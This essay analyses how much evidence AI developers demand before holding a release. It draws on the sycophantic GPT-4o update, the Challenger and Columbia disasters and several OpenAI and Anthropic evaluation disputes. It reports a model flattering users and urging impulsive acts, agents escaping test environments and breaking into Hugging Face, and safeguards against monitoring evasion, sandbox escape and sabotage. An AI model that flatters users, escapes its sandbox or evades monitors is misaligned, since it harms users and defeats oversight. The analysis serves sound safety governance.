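A simple example shows where the needless holds come from. A developer tests 100 models every day, five of which are faulty. A faulty model always fails the test, and a sound model fails two times in three. A fail is therefore 1.5 times as likely from a faulty model, and a single pass proves that a model is sound. After two days, all five faulty models and about 42 of the 95 sound ones have failed every test, so the 10% rule holds 47 models, 42 of them needlessly. The 50% rule holds only about four sound models, because most sound models have passed a test by day 8. The 95% rule holds a sound model about once in every 460 releases.

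The stakes determine whether 42 needless holds are too many. Let B be the benefit lost by a needless hold, L the loss from releasing a faulty model, and p the probability that the fault is real. Releasing the model has an expected loss of pL, and holding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. These are equal when p = B/(B + L), so the developer should hold the model if p is higher. If a faulty release is nine times as bad as a needless hold, then L = 9B, and the developer should hold the model when p is above 10%.

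By the same formula, a 95% rule makes sense only if a needless hold is 19 times as bad as releasing a faulty model. Few people would defend that for a dangerous fault, but a manager can impose such a rule without meaning to by telling a worried employee to come back with proof. If L is more than 19 times B, the break-even probability falls below the 5% that staff started with, and they should hold the model before any evidence comes in. Precautionary classification rests on similar reasoning.

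B also depends on how long the hold lasts. If B is a tenth as large for a one-day delay as for a full hold, and one day is enough to settle the question, the break-even probability in the same example falls from 10% to about 1%. A developer should therefore require much less evidence to run another test than to cancel a release.

### What does the example leave out?

In the example, evidence arrives every day by itself, but in a company somebody has to get permission, computing power and staff time to look for it. If the team can test only every other day, the 50% rule takes about 16 days instead of 8. If a manager wants to see a 50% probability before approving any tests, the team may never gather enough evidence to reach it.

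The example also treats each day's evidence as independent. Fifteen runs of the same leaked set of biology questions might provide little more information than one run, and one run would raise the probability only from 5% to 7%. Staff who counted all fifteen runs separately would think the probability had reached 96%. Correlated tests can therefore lead to a needless hold if staff miss the correlation, or a late one if they notice it.

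People may also stop raising concerns if they expect a demand for proof. Suppose three employees each notice something different, and each observation is three times as likely if the fault is real. On its own, each observation raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 14%. Together, if they are independent, they raise it to about 59%. Under a 50% rule, none of the three employees has enough evidence alone to justify a hold, and if they all keep quiet, nobody learns that their combined evidence would justify one.

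Release pressure can make all of this worse, because people who want to meet a deadline have a reason to read ambiguous results favourably and to put off tests that might reveal problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

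Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The main warning was therefore the testers' unease, which could not formally block the release. OpenAI considered withholding the update based on their impressions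 alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

Those signals were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests also used such ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how sycophantic models can exploit quirks in their human evaluators, so that answers look preferable without being better. User approval should leave the log-odds of sycophancy unchanged if users are as likely to approve of a sycophantic model as a balanced one, and raise them slightly if users prefer flattery.

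Suppose the model had a 5% chance of a serious behavioural fault before anyone tried it, and the testers were three times as likely to feel uneasy with such a fault as without one. Their unease would raise the probability to about 14%, which is enough to delay the launch if the threshold is 10% but not if it is 50%. OpenAI hasn't published estimates of this kind, but its decision to launch is consistent with a burden of proof that the testers' impressions couldn't meet.

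The evidence came much faster after the launch. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored the update over the next two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first response came about three days after the rollout began, and the rollback was complete after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

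OpenAI hasn't said when the testers first spoke up, so we don't know how long before the launch they did. Holding the launch might not have exposed the fault. The testers had noticed something odd but hadn't identified it, and another week of the same tests might have produced the same good scores. A hold would have helped most if staff had used it to ask what the testers were reacting to and write a new test.

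Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteer users try some releases early and give feedback. It also promised to block launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This changes what counts as evidence, but OpenAI didn't say how strong the testers' concern has to be, so a future team could still decide that a model seeming "slightly off" isn't enough to block a launch.

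### Challenger: less than a day to prove danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature might be around 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

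Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. More hot gas had leaked past the first seal on the flight at 53°F than on any other. But somebody on that evening's conference call with NASA pointed out that there had also been a leak on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he couldn't quantify his concern. He and a colleague had been trying to get data on the O-rings' resilience since October.

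Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, first recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA officials challenged his reasoning, and one of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour, overrode their engineers and came back in favour of launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but on this call it felt it had to show the opposite, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

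Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any "proof" that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held even on Challenger's last flight. The engineers could have been right that the launch was too dangerous and still have had no way to prove that a seal would fail.

The engineers also had only about 21 hours between their first meeting about the forecast and the launch. Nobody could run new tests on cold joints overnight, so demanding proof amounted to deciding to launch.

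The two sides were also weighing different delays. In the early evening, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, a delay of a few hours. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to creating a new launch rule "on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights, and said that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. B is very different for a short hold than for a permanent temperature limit, so Mulloy's objection to the limit was a poor reason to reject a few hours' wait.

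On paper, NASA had already put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly. After a seal was damaged in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on later launches, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The senior officials in charge of the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol's management first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Further damage should have raised their estimate of the danger, but each safe landing made the next flight easier to justify.

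### Columbia: proof before pictures

Engineers had more time after the launch of the shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003. The next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, NASA staff studying the launch footage saw that debris had hit the shuttle. A large piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, 15 days after they spotted the strike, and all seven crew members died.

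The engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three requests. On 22 January, NASA asked the military to start preparing, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, but she never asked the engineers who were analysing the damage.

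A contractor's manager told one of that group's leaders that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what this meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but concluded that they couldn't call it mandatory. They had to use their damage assessment to show that they needed the pictures, but they couldn't make the assessment reliable without them.

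Getting the pictures would probably have been little trouble compared with what was at stake. Ham worried that turning the shuttle would interrupt the crew's experiments and disrupt the schedule. But the investigators found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its main contractors had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or how much they would cost. In the terms of the earlier example, NASA required something like the evidence needed for a hold before it would allow a test.

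Ham had a better argument when she said that there was little anyone could do about damage in orbit. If that was true, even perfect pictures couldn't have saved the crew, so there was almost no value in taking them. But managers hadn't established that it was true. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, had already listed possible changes to the way the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, although his team later found that no alternative route would substantially reduce the heating near the damage.

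The engineers did have one alarming result, from a computer program called Crater, which predicted that the foam had gone deeper than the full thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage and didn't account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. Yet one dimension of the foam was three times the largest for which anyone had validated the program, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. According to a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect, even without good pictures. The engineers were partly responsible too, because they had explained away evidence that could have supported their request.

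Some of them also kept their doubts to themselves. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Others told investigators they had feared ridicule. Managers had a reason to prefer good news, since finding that the foam was dangerous could have delayed the next shuttle flight, due in about a month. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the investigators as saying that managers in both accidents might have changed their view of the risk if not for "many missing signals".

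### How much of this applies to AI?

In all three cases, decision-makers put the burden of proof on the people with doubts without changing any written rule. NASA's procedures still required proof that a shuttle was ready, and OpenAI's expert testers were still part of its launch process. Even a developer with a strict safety framework can therefore make a launch very hard to delay, if managers respond to each concern by asking for data that nobody has collected.

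The engineering is less similar. Boisjoly could describe the failure he feared and explain how cold would cause it. GPT-4o's testers had only an impression, so a sensible reviewer would probably have given it less weight than his warning. But AI developers can often get further evidence more easily than NASA could, for example by giving a new model to 1% of users and watching what happens.

Developers can also undo many of their mistakes, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. Being able to reverse a release reduces L and so raises the level of suspicion needed to justify a hold. The decision is more like a shuttle launch when developers can't undo the harm. They can't recall published weights, and restoring an old model doesn't stop an attack that somebody has already planned with the new one.

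The shuttle inquiries also began with disasters. They don't record how often engineers raised similar worries, managers overruled them, and the flight went well. Without those cases, nobody can work out from the two accidents how many needless delays a lower burden of proof would have caused.

### The case for a high burden

On the morning of Challenger's launch, NASA also overrode a concern about ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it couldn't assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice wouldn't hit the shuttle, and managers went ahead. The Commission criticised them for appearing to make Rockwell prove that the launch was unsafe, but found that the ice hadn't caused the accident. A delay because of the ice could have saved the crew only if it had happened to give the O-rings time to warm up.

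False alarms would be more common at a company that changes its models often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. If anyone who felt uneasy could stop an update indefinitely, users would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes. Delaying Astra, for example, would have left customers with its predecessor's weaker refusals, but Astra is also better at hacking, so it isn't obvious which model was safer to deploy.

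Mulloy's complaint about new rules on the eve of a launch is partly valid here too. If staff can invent a new requirement whenever they dislike a result, nobody knows when testing is finished. And if nine in ten holds turn out to be unnecessary, people may start to treat even the necessary one as a formality.

Waiting can also be the better choice. Suppose each of the 100 models from earlier is due for release on day 5. The 10% rule stops all five faulty models but causes 42 needless holds, for a total loss of 42B. The 50% rule acts too late to stop any of the five, for a total loss of 5L, ignoring any holds after release. If L is 9B, the 50% rule's loss is 45B and the two rules are nearly equal. If L is only 5B, perhaps because the developer can undo a bad release quickly, the loss is 25B and the 50% rule is clearly better. If L is 100B, the loss is 500B and the 10% rule is far better.

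But this comparison assumes the full B for every needless hold. If staff keep testing during the hold, about 30 of the 42 sound models will pass a test by day 5 and be released on time. The other 12 or so will be released late, but they will need only three more days on average to pass. The 10% rule then looks good even at L = 5B. It looks much worse if nobody is assigned to continue testing, because a sound model can then stay on hold for as long as a faulty one.

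## What happened when developers shortened or skipped evaluation?

The best-known cases involve OpenAI. People went ahead without approval, said a rule didn't apply, worked faster, or interpreted a rule as requiring less. None of these cases seems to have begun with an open request to skip a required step.

The two earliest cases concern the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI set up with its business partner, Microsoft, to review AI systems before release. OpenAI set it up before publishing its first safety framework.

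### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing search users in India, before the model's public release and without the board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in the New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper that summarised their findings, OpenAI had advised against the test, and the users didn't know they were trying a new model.

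Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which he co-founded. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model didn't pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" for more powerful technology. Low-risk cases matter because a company that skips reviews while its models are weak has to start doing them properly once the models become dangerous, and it needs the reviews to know when that happens.

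Campbell described the test under oath, so the main doubt is about who at OpenAI knew of it and when. Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting. Windows Central adds that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was present but didn't mention it. But Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft's test was not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time, in which case Altman may not have known about it. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there must have known. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

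OpenAI's advice didn't stop the test, so the review seems to have depended on Microsoft's cooperation. If its agreement with Microsoft allowed it, OpenAI could have made the board harder to bypass by keeping the model out of Microsoft's live products until the board approved it. Without such a barrier, a partner that expects the board to refuse has little reason to ask for approval.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

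The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, was about whether the board had to review it at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department didn't think a new model needed to go to the board. When lawyers asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker for the model's name.

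Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department. According to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026), a Brazilian news report, she found that Kwon and Altman were saying different things. That is consistent with her view that Altman's statement was false, but it doesn't show whether he lied or misunderstood what Kwon had told him. Her testimony is about what Altman told her and doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without a review.

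No court has ruled on the point. A jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its original mission.

If Murati's account is right, Altman told her the legal department had decided that the requirement didn't cover the model, when it had made no such decision. This claim meant that nobody had to argue the model was safe. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether an agreement with Microsoft covers a particular model, but not whether the model is dangerous. Murati heard about the supposed ruling by word of mouth, so she had to find its source and ask him. A short written ruling that named the model, the decision-maker and the reasons would have spared her this work and made a false or garbled version much harder to pass on.

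Today, SAG's recorded rulings on scope would help in a similar case, provided that somebody sent it the question.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after publishing its first Preparedness Framework. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, the company invited people to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests, and the team had less than a week to finish them. The Decoder reported that the testing took one week.

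OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company hadn't cut corners. A company representative also said the preparedness team had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal. The reports were about how fast the staff had to work, not about a particular test they left out, so these replies don't contradict them.

Whether a week is enough depends on the test. An automated evaluation that needs 1,000 hours of computing can finish in a day on enough machines, but if a red-teamer needs three days to learn a model's weak points, three people with one day each can't do the same work.

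Repairs take time too. Suppose testing takes three days, fixing a fault takes another three, and testing the fixed model takes three more. The developer then needs nine days to release a repaired model. A seven-day schedule works only if the first round of tests finds nothing that needs fixing, so the staff know while testing that any serious finding will delay the launch.

The party invitations would have made this worse, because a delay is more embarrassing and expensive after a company has announced a date. In the terms of the previous section, the company had raised B, the cost of a needless hold, before it had any test results. It could have avoided this by testing before it sent the invitations.

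The Decoder suggested either that OpenAI was reckless or that its managers thought people exaggerated the dangers of current AI. It recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that two students matched the model's performance a few months later. OpenAI's later evaluations give some support to the managers' supposed view. In April 2025, the company wrote that these had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. If those evaluations were right, the hurry over GPT-4o probably didn't let a catastrophic capability through. But nobody could have relied on GPT-4o's results before the tests were done, and the framework's tests didn't look for every kind of harm, as the sycophantic update to the same model showed a year later.

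Developers don't need an exception to shorten the evaluation schedule unless the rules set a minimum time, and OpenAI's current framework doesn't set one. A team that runs every required test in two days complies as fully as one that takes two months. A minimum would be easy to check, but it would delay releases whose tests take only two days. A rule requiring staff to report which tests they shortened, and what they would have done with another week, would be more useful to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

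### A missing report or a missing test?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, according to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*. The article then discusses the dangers of a model released "without safety evaluation", but a missing report doesn't show that OpenAI skipped evaluation, because it could have tested the model thoroughly without publishing the results.

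The framework OpenAI adopted that same month allows this, because OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments" and doesn't define "major". OpenAI could therefore write a full Capabilities Report on a modest new model and not publish it.

When a developer tests a model but keeps the results private, the people deciding on the release still have the evidence, but the public can't check the tests for mistakes, such as a set of biology questions that is too easy. Nobody has that evidence if the developer skips the tests, and a report published after the release comes too late to inform the decision.

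Outsiders usually can't tell these situations apart. A developer could mostly solve this by publishing a single page that lists the tests it ran before release, their dates, and whether any score reached a preset level. This would take much less work than a system card, and a developer that had run the tests would have little reason to refuse.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it launched that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold, so the rating was precautionary. Fortune (2026) reported that the protections included safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and enforcement based on threat intelligence.

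Those protections mostly target people who misuse the model. OpenAI's framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI hadn't put the required misalignment safeguards in place. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may also have broken a California law that had just begun to require large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

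OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including SAG. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

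The disputed wording is in a table that lists the risks of a High cyber model in one column and the safeguards in the next. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that such a model, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, might get around the company's monitoring or escape its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention autonomy.

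OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. The misalignment safeguards presumably exist to prevent the escape described beside them, and a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and he and the Midas Project have the better argument about the table's wording. OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, including the one about large-scale internal use, and could have added one about autonomy.

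Another table in the framework is unclear about when OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards. Under long-range autonomy, the table lists requiring this report as a "potential response" if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This could mean every such model, or only those that are also autonomous. The word "potential" also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI has committed to the report at all.

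OpenAI could also have used its argument about autonomy without denying that the requirement applied. In the framework's guidance on misalignment, "lack of autonomous capability" is one of the claims staff can make to show that the risk is under control. Staff could have put the test results in a Safeguards Report and asked SAG whether it was confident in them.

The two routes place the burden of proof differently, although SAG's members judged the model's autonomy anyway. To use the claim in a Safeguards Report, staff need tests that show the model *cannot* act autonomously in the dangerous way. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. A poor test could easily produce that result for an autonomous model, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

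The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, less advanced model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's claim less reassuring but doesn't refute it, because a model can outperform all its rivals at working alone and still be unable to carry out a major cyberattack without help.

OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability, although it couldn't establish this. It also couldn't measure long-range autonomy definitively, but assumed that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

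Even on the Midas Project's reading, whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on how it used the model internally. The safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework doesn't define, and releasing a model to customers isn't internal deployment. OpenAI may well have given its most capable coding model to many of its own programmers, but an investigator would have to confirm that.

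Nolan reported that California's Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The agents got out of their test environment, which resembles the danger in the risk column, but they ran on experimental models, so the incident isn't good evidence about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

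OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by changing the sentence before the release. Under its framework's amendment procedure, SAG reviews a proposed change and sends a recommendation to leadership. Instead, OpenAI clarified the rule in the system card, the same document it used to show that it had followed the rule.

### The missing risk levels for Astra

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control. OpenAI had promised these assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework in May.

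Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that the framework calls for OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each risk gets a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards OpenAI has committed to apply. The article says the Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, or Astra in September.

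OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and it said it published its results in system cards and safety frameworks. In effect, OpenAI treated the May document as describing how its existing process met the law, while the Midas Project treated it as a separate set of promises.

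For cybersecurity, this might be mostly a matter of presentation. OpenAI published a Critical rating for Astra, and a reader could guess that it corresponds to a high level under the other system. Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for it. OpenAI did publish results from some relevant tests, such as whether Astra would attack the security systems around it, but readers can't tell from these how serious the company thinks the overall risk is.

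OpenAI may have assigned the levels privately, in which case it only failed to publish them. Otherwise, it didn't use the levels to choose its safeguards, which it had said it would do, even if the safeguards it chose by other means were just as good.

### Removing safeguards in order to test

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while it trains and experiments with its models, and that it missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

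OpenAI's standard evaluation already measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so removing safeguards isn't in itself a departure from it. The more serious allegation is that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed, exploitable environment without proper oversight. If that is true, the evaluation itself created the danger, and more testing under the same conditions would have increased it.

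No court has yet tested any of this. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI developer had identified.

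### How many were open requests for an exception?

The table leaves out the lawsuit, which isn't about shortened or skipped evaluation.

| Case | What was missing or in dispute | How it came about | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | The safety board's approval | Microsoft went ahead without it | Journalists and court testimony |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whether the board had to review the model | Alleged false report of a scope decision | Journalists and court testimony |
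| GPT-4o | Time for testing | Compressed schedule | Sources who spoke to journalists |
| GPT-4.1 | Public safety report | Unclear | No report appeared |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI's reading of disputed wording | A watchdog compared public documents |
| GPT-5.6 and Astra | Published risk levels | OpenAI relied on its other framework | A watchdog compared public documents |

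None of the six cases is known to have involved an open request for an exception. One involved an alleged decision about scope, two depended on how OpenAI interpreted its own rules, and two involved going ahead without approval or in a hurry. GPT-4.1 is harder to classify because OpenAI might have decided that the release wasn't "major" or might simply not have written a report.

Open requests may be more common than the public cases suggest. An approved exception gives employees little to complain about, and a watchdog can't find it if the company doesn't publish it. Suppose a company approves 50 exceptions properly and takes 50 shortcuts, and outsiders hear about one of the exceptions and five of the shortcuts. They might conclude that the company rarely asks permission, although it does so half the time. Refused requests are even less likely to become public, since the developer then runs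 the test as usual.

The sample is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI is worse than other developers. Musk's lawsuit put former OpenAI employees under oath, and the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system cards with its detailed frameworks. Lapses would be much harder to identify at a developer with vague rules or none. Some lapses become known only because the developer reports them, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations in 2024.

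Nobody has publicly traced a serious accident to the missing step in any of the six cases. This is mildly reassuring, but six is a small number. If each shortcut had a 5% chance of letting a serious fault through, there would still be about a 74% chance that none of the six did.

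## What happened when developers did more than the routine required?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given models stronger safeguards without proof that the models were dangerous, and in 2026 they also held back training, tests and one release. Most of the extra safeguards came from precautionary classification, under which a model gets them if tests can't rule out a danger, even if no test has shown one.

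The evidence may not show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen. On that evidence, a company that requires proof of danger before adding safeguards would release the model without them, while a company that requires proof of safety before leaving them out would add them.

Danger is also much easier to demonstrate than to rule out, because a single working attack is enough to demonstrate it. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.133), so 100 failures can't rule out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at that confidence would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Even that would cover only the testers' own methods, and a more skilled attacker might succeed on the first try.

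Developers seem to use the phrase "cannot rule out" only when the evidence of danger is already fairly strong. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any advanced model.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned that its next model might well need ASL-3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a later trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic didn't conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It activated both ASL-3 standards when it released the model on 22 May.

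Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The activation was close to routine because Anthropic had decided months earlier what to do if the results were unclear.

Anthropic had also prepared the safeguards. In October 2024, it published a plan with four layers: controls on who could use a model, filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower analysis of completed answers, and a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. Because this work was under way seven months before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic could respond to doubt about the model by releasing it with safeguards instead of delaying it for long. A company without such preparations would have had to delay the model or release it unprotected,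 so its staff would have had a strong reason to conclude from the results that the model was harmless.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before activating it. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded theft by any other sophisticated insider and by any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it reduced the protection that the standard required.

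Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so anyone who wanted weaker safeguards would have to produce that evidence.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had outlined stronger safeguards that June, as its models approached the threshold. Again, the classification led OpenAI to add protections but did not stop the release.

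### A sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic took a different kind of precaution on 10 February 2026, when it published a report on Claude Opus 4.6's risk of sabotage. Its policy required a special safety argument for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The argument had to identify the main ways a model with misaligned goals might cause harm and explain what the company had done about them. Anthropic published the report even though it had judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold that required this argument.

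Anthropic explained that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had anticipated this when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and had promised to write such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. The decision to write the report therefore depended on whether the new model was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which was easier to judge than whether it had crossed the threshold.

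This kind of precaution places no burden on users, since it adds no filters and blocks no requests. It also provides no direct protection, because somebody still has to fix any weakness a sabotage report describes. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and made broader Risk Reports a regular duty, so much of the extra work became routine.

### Astra in August

OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra. OpenAI says that after several days of striking test results, it concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights.

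This was a preliminary assessment, not a formal Critical rating, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for confirmation before tightening security, the new controls could have been delayed by up to 26 days while its staff were running experiments with a model that could break into hardened systems.

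OpenAI, by contrast, underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face in July could do. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave this as the reason it hadn't been monitoring the model. OpenAI hadn't required anyone to prove that the model was weak before leaving it unmonitored.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of its precautions for Astra, added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. After release, the safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work that had little to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that long-running tasks might stop by mistake.

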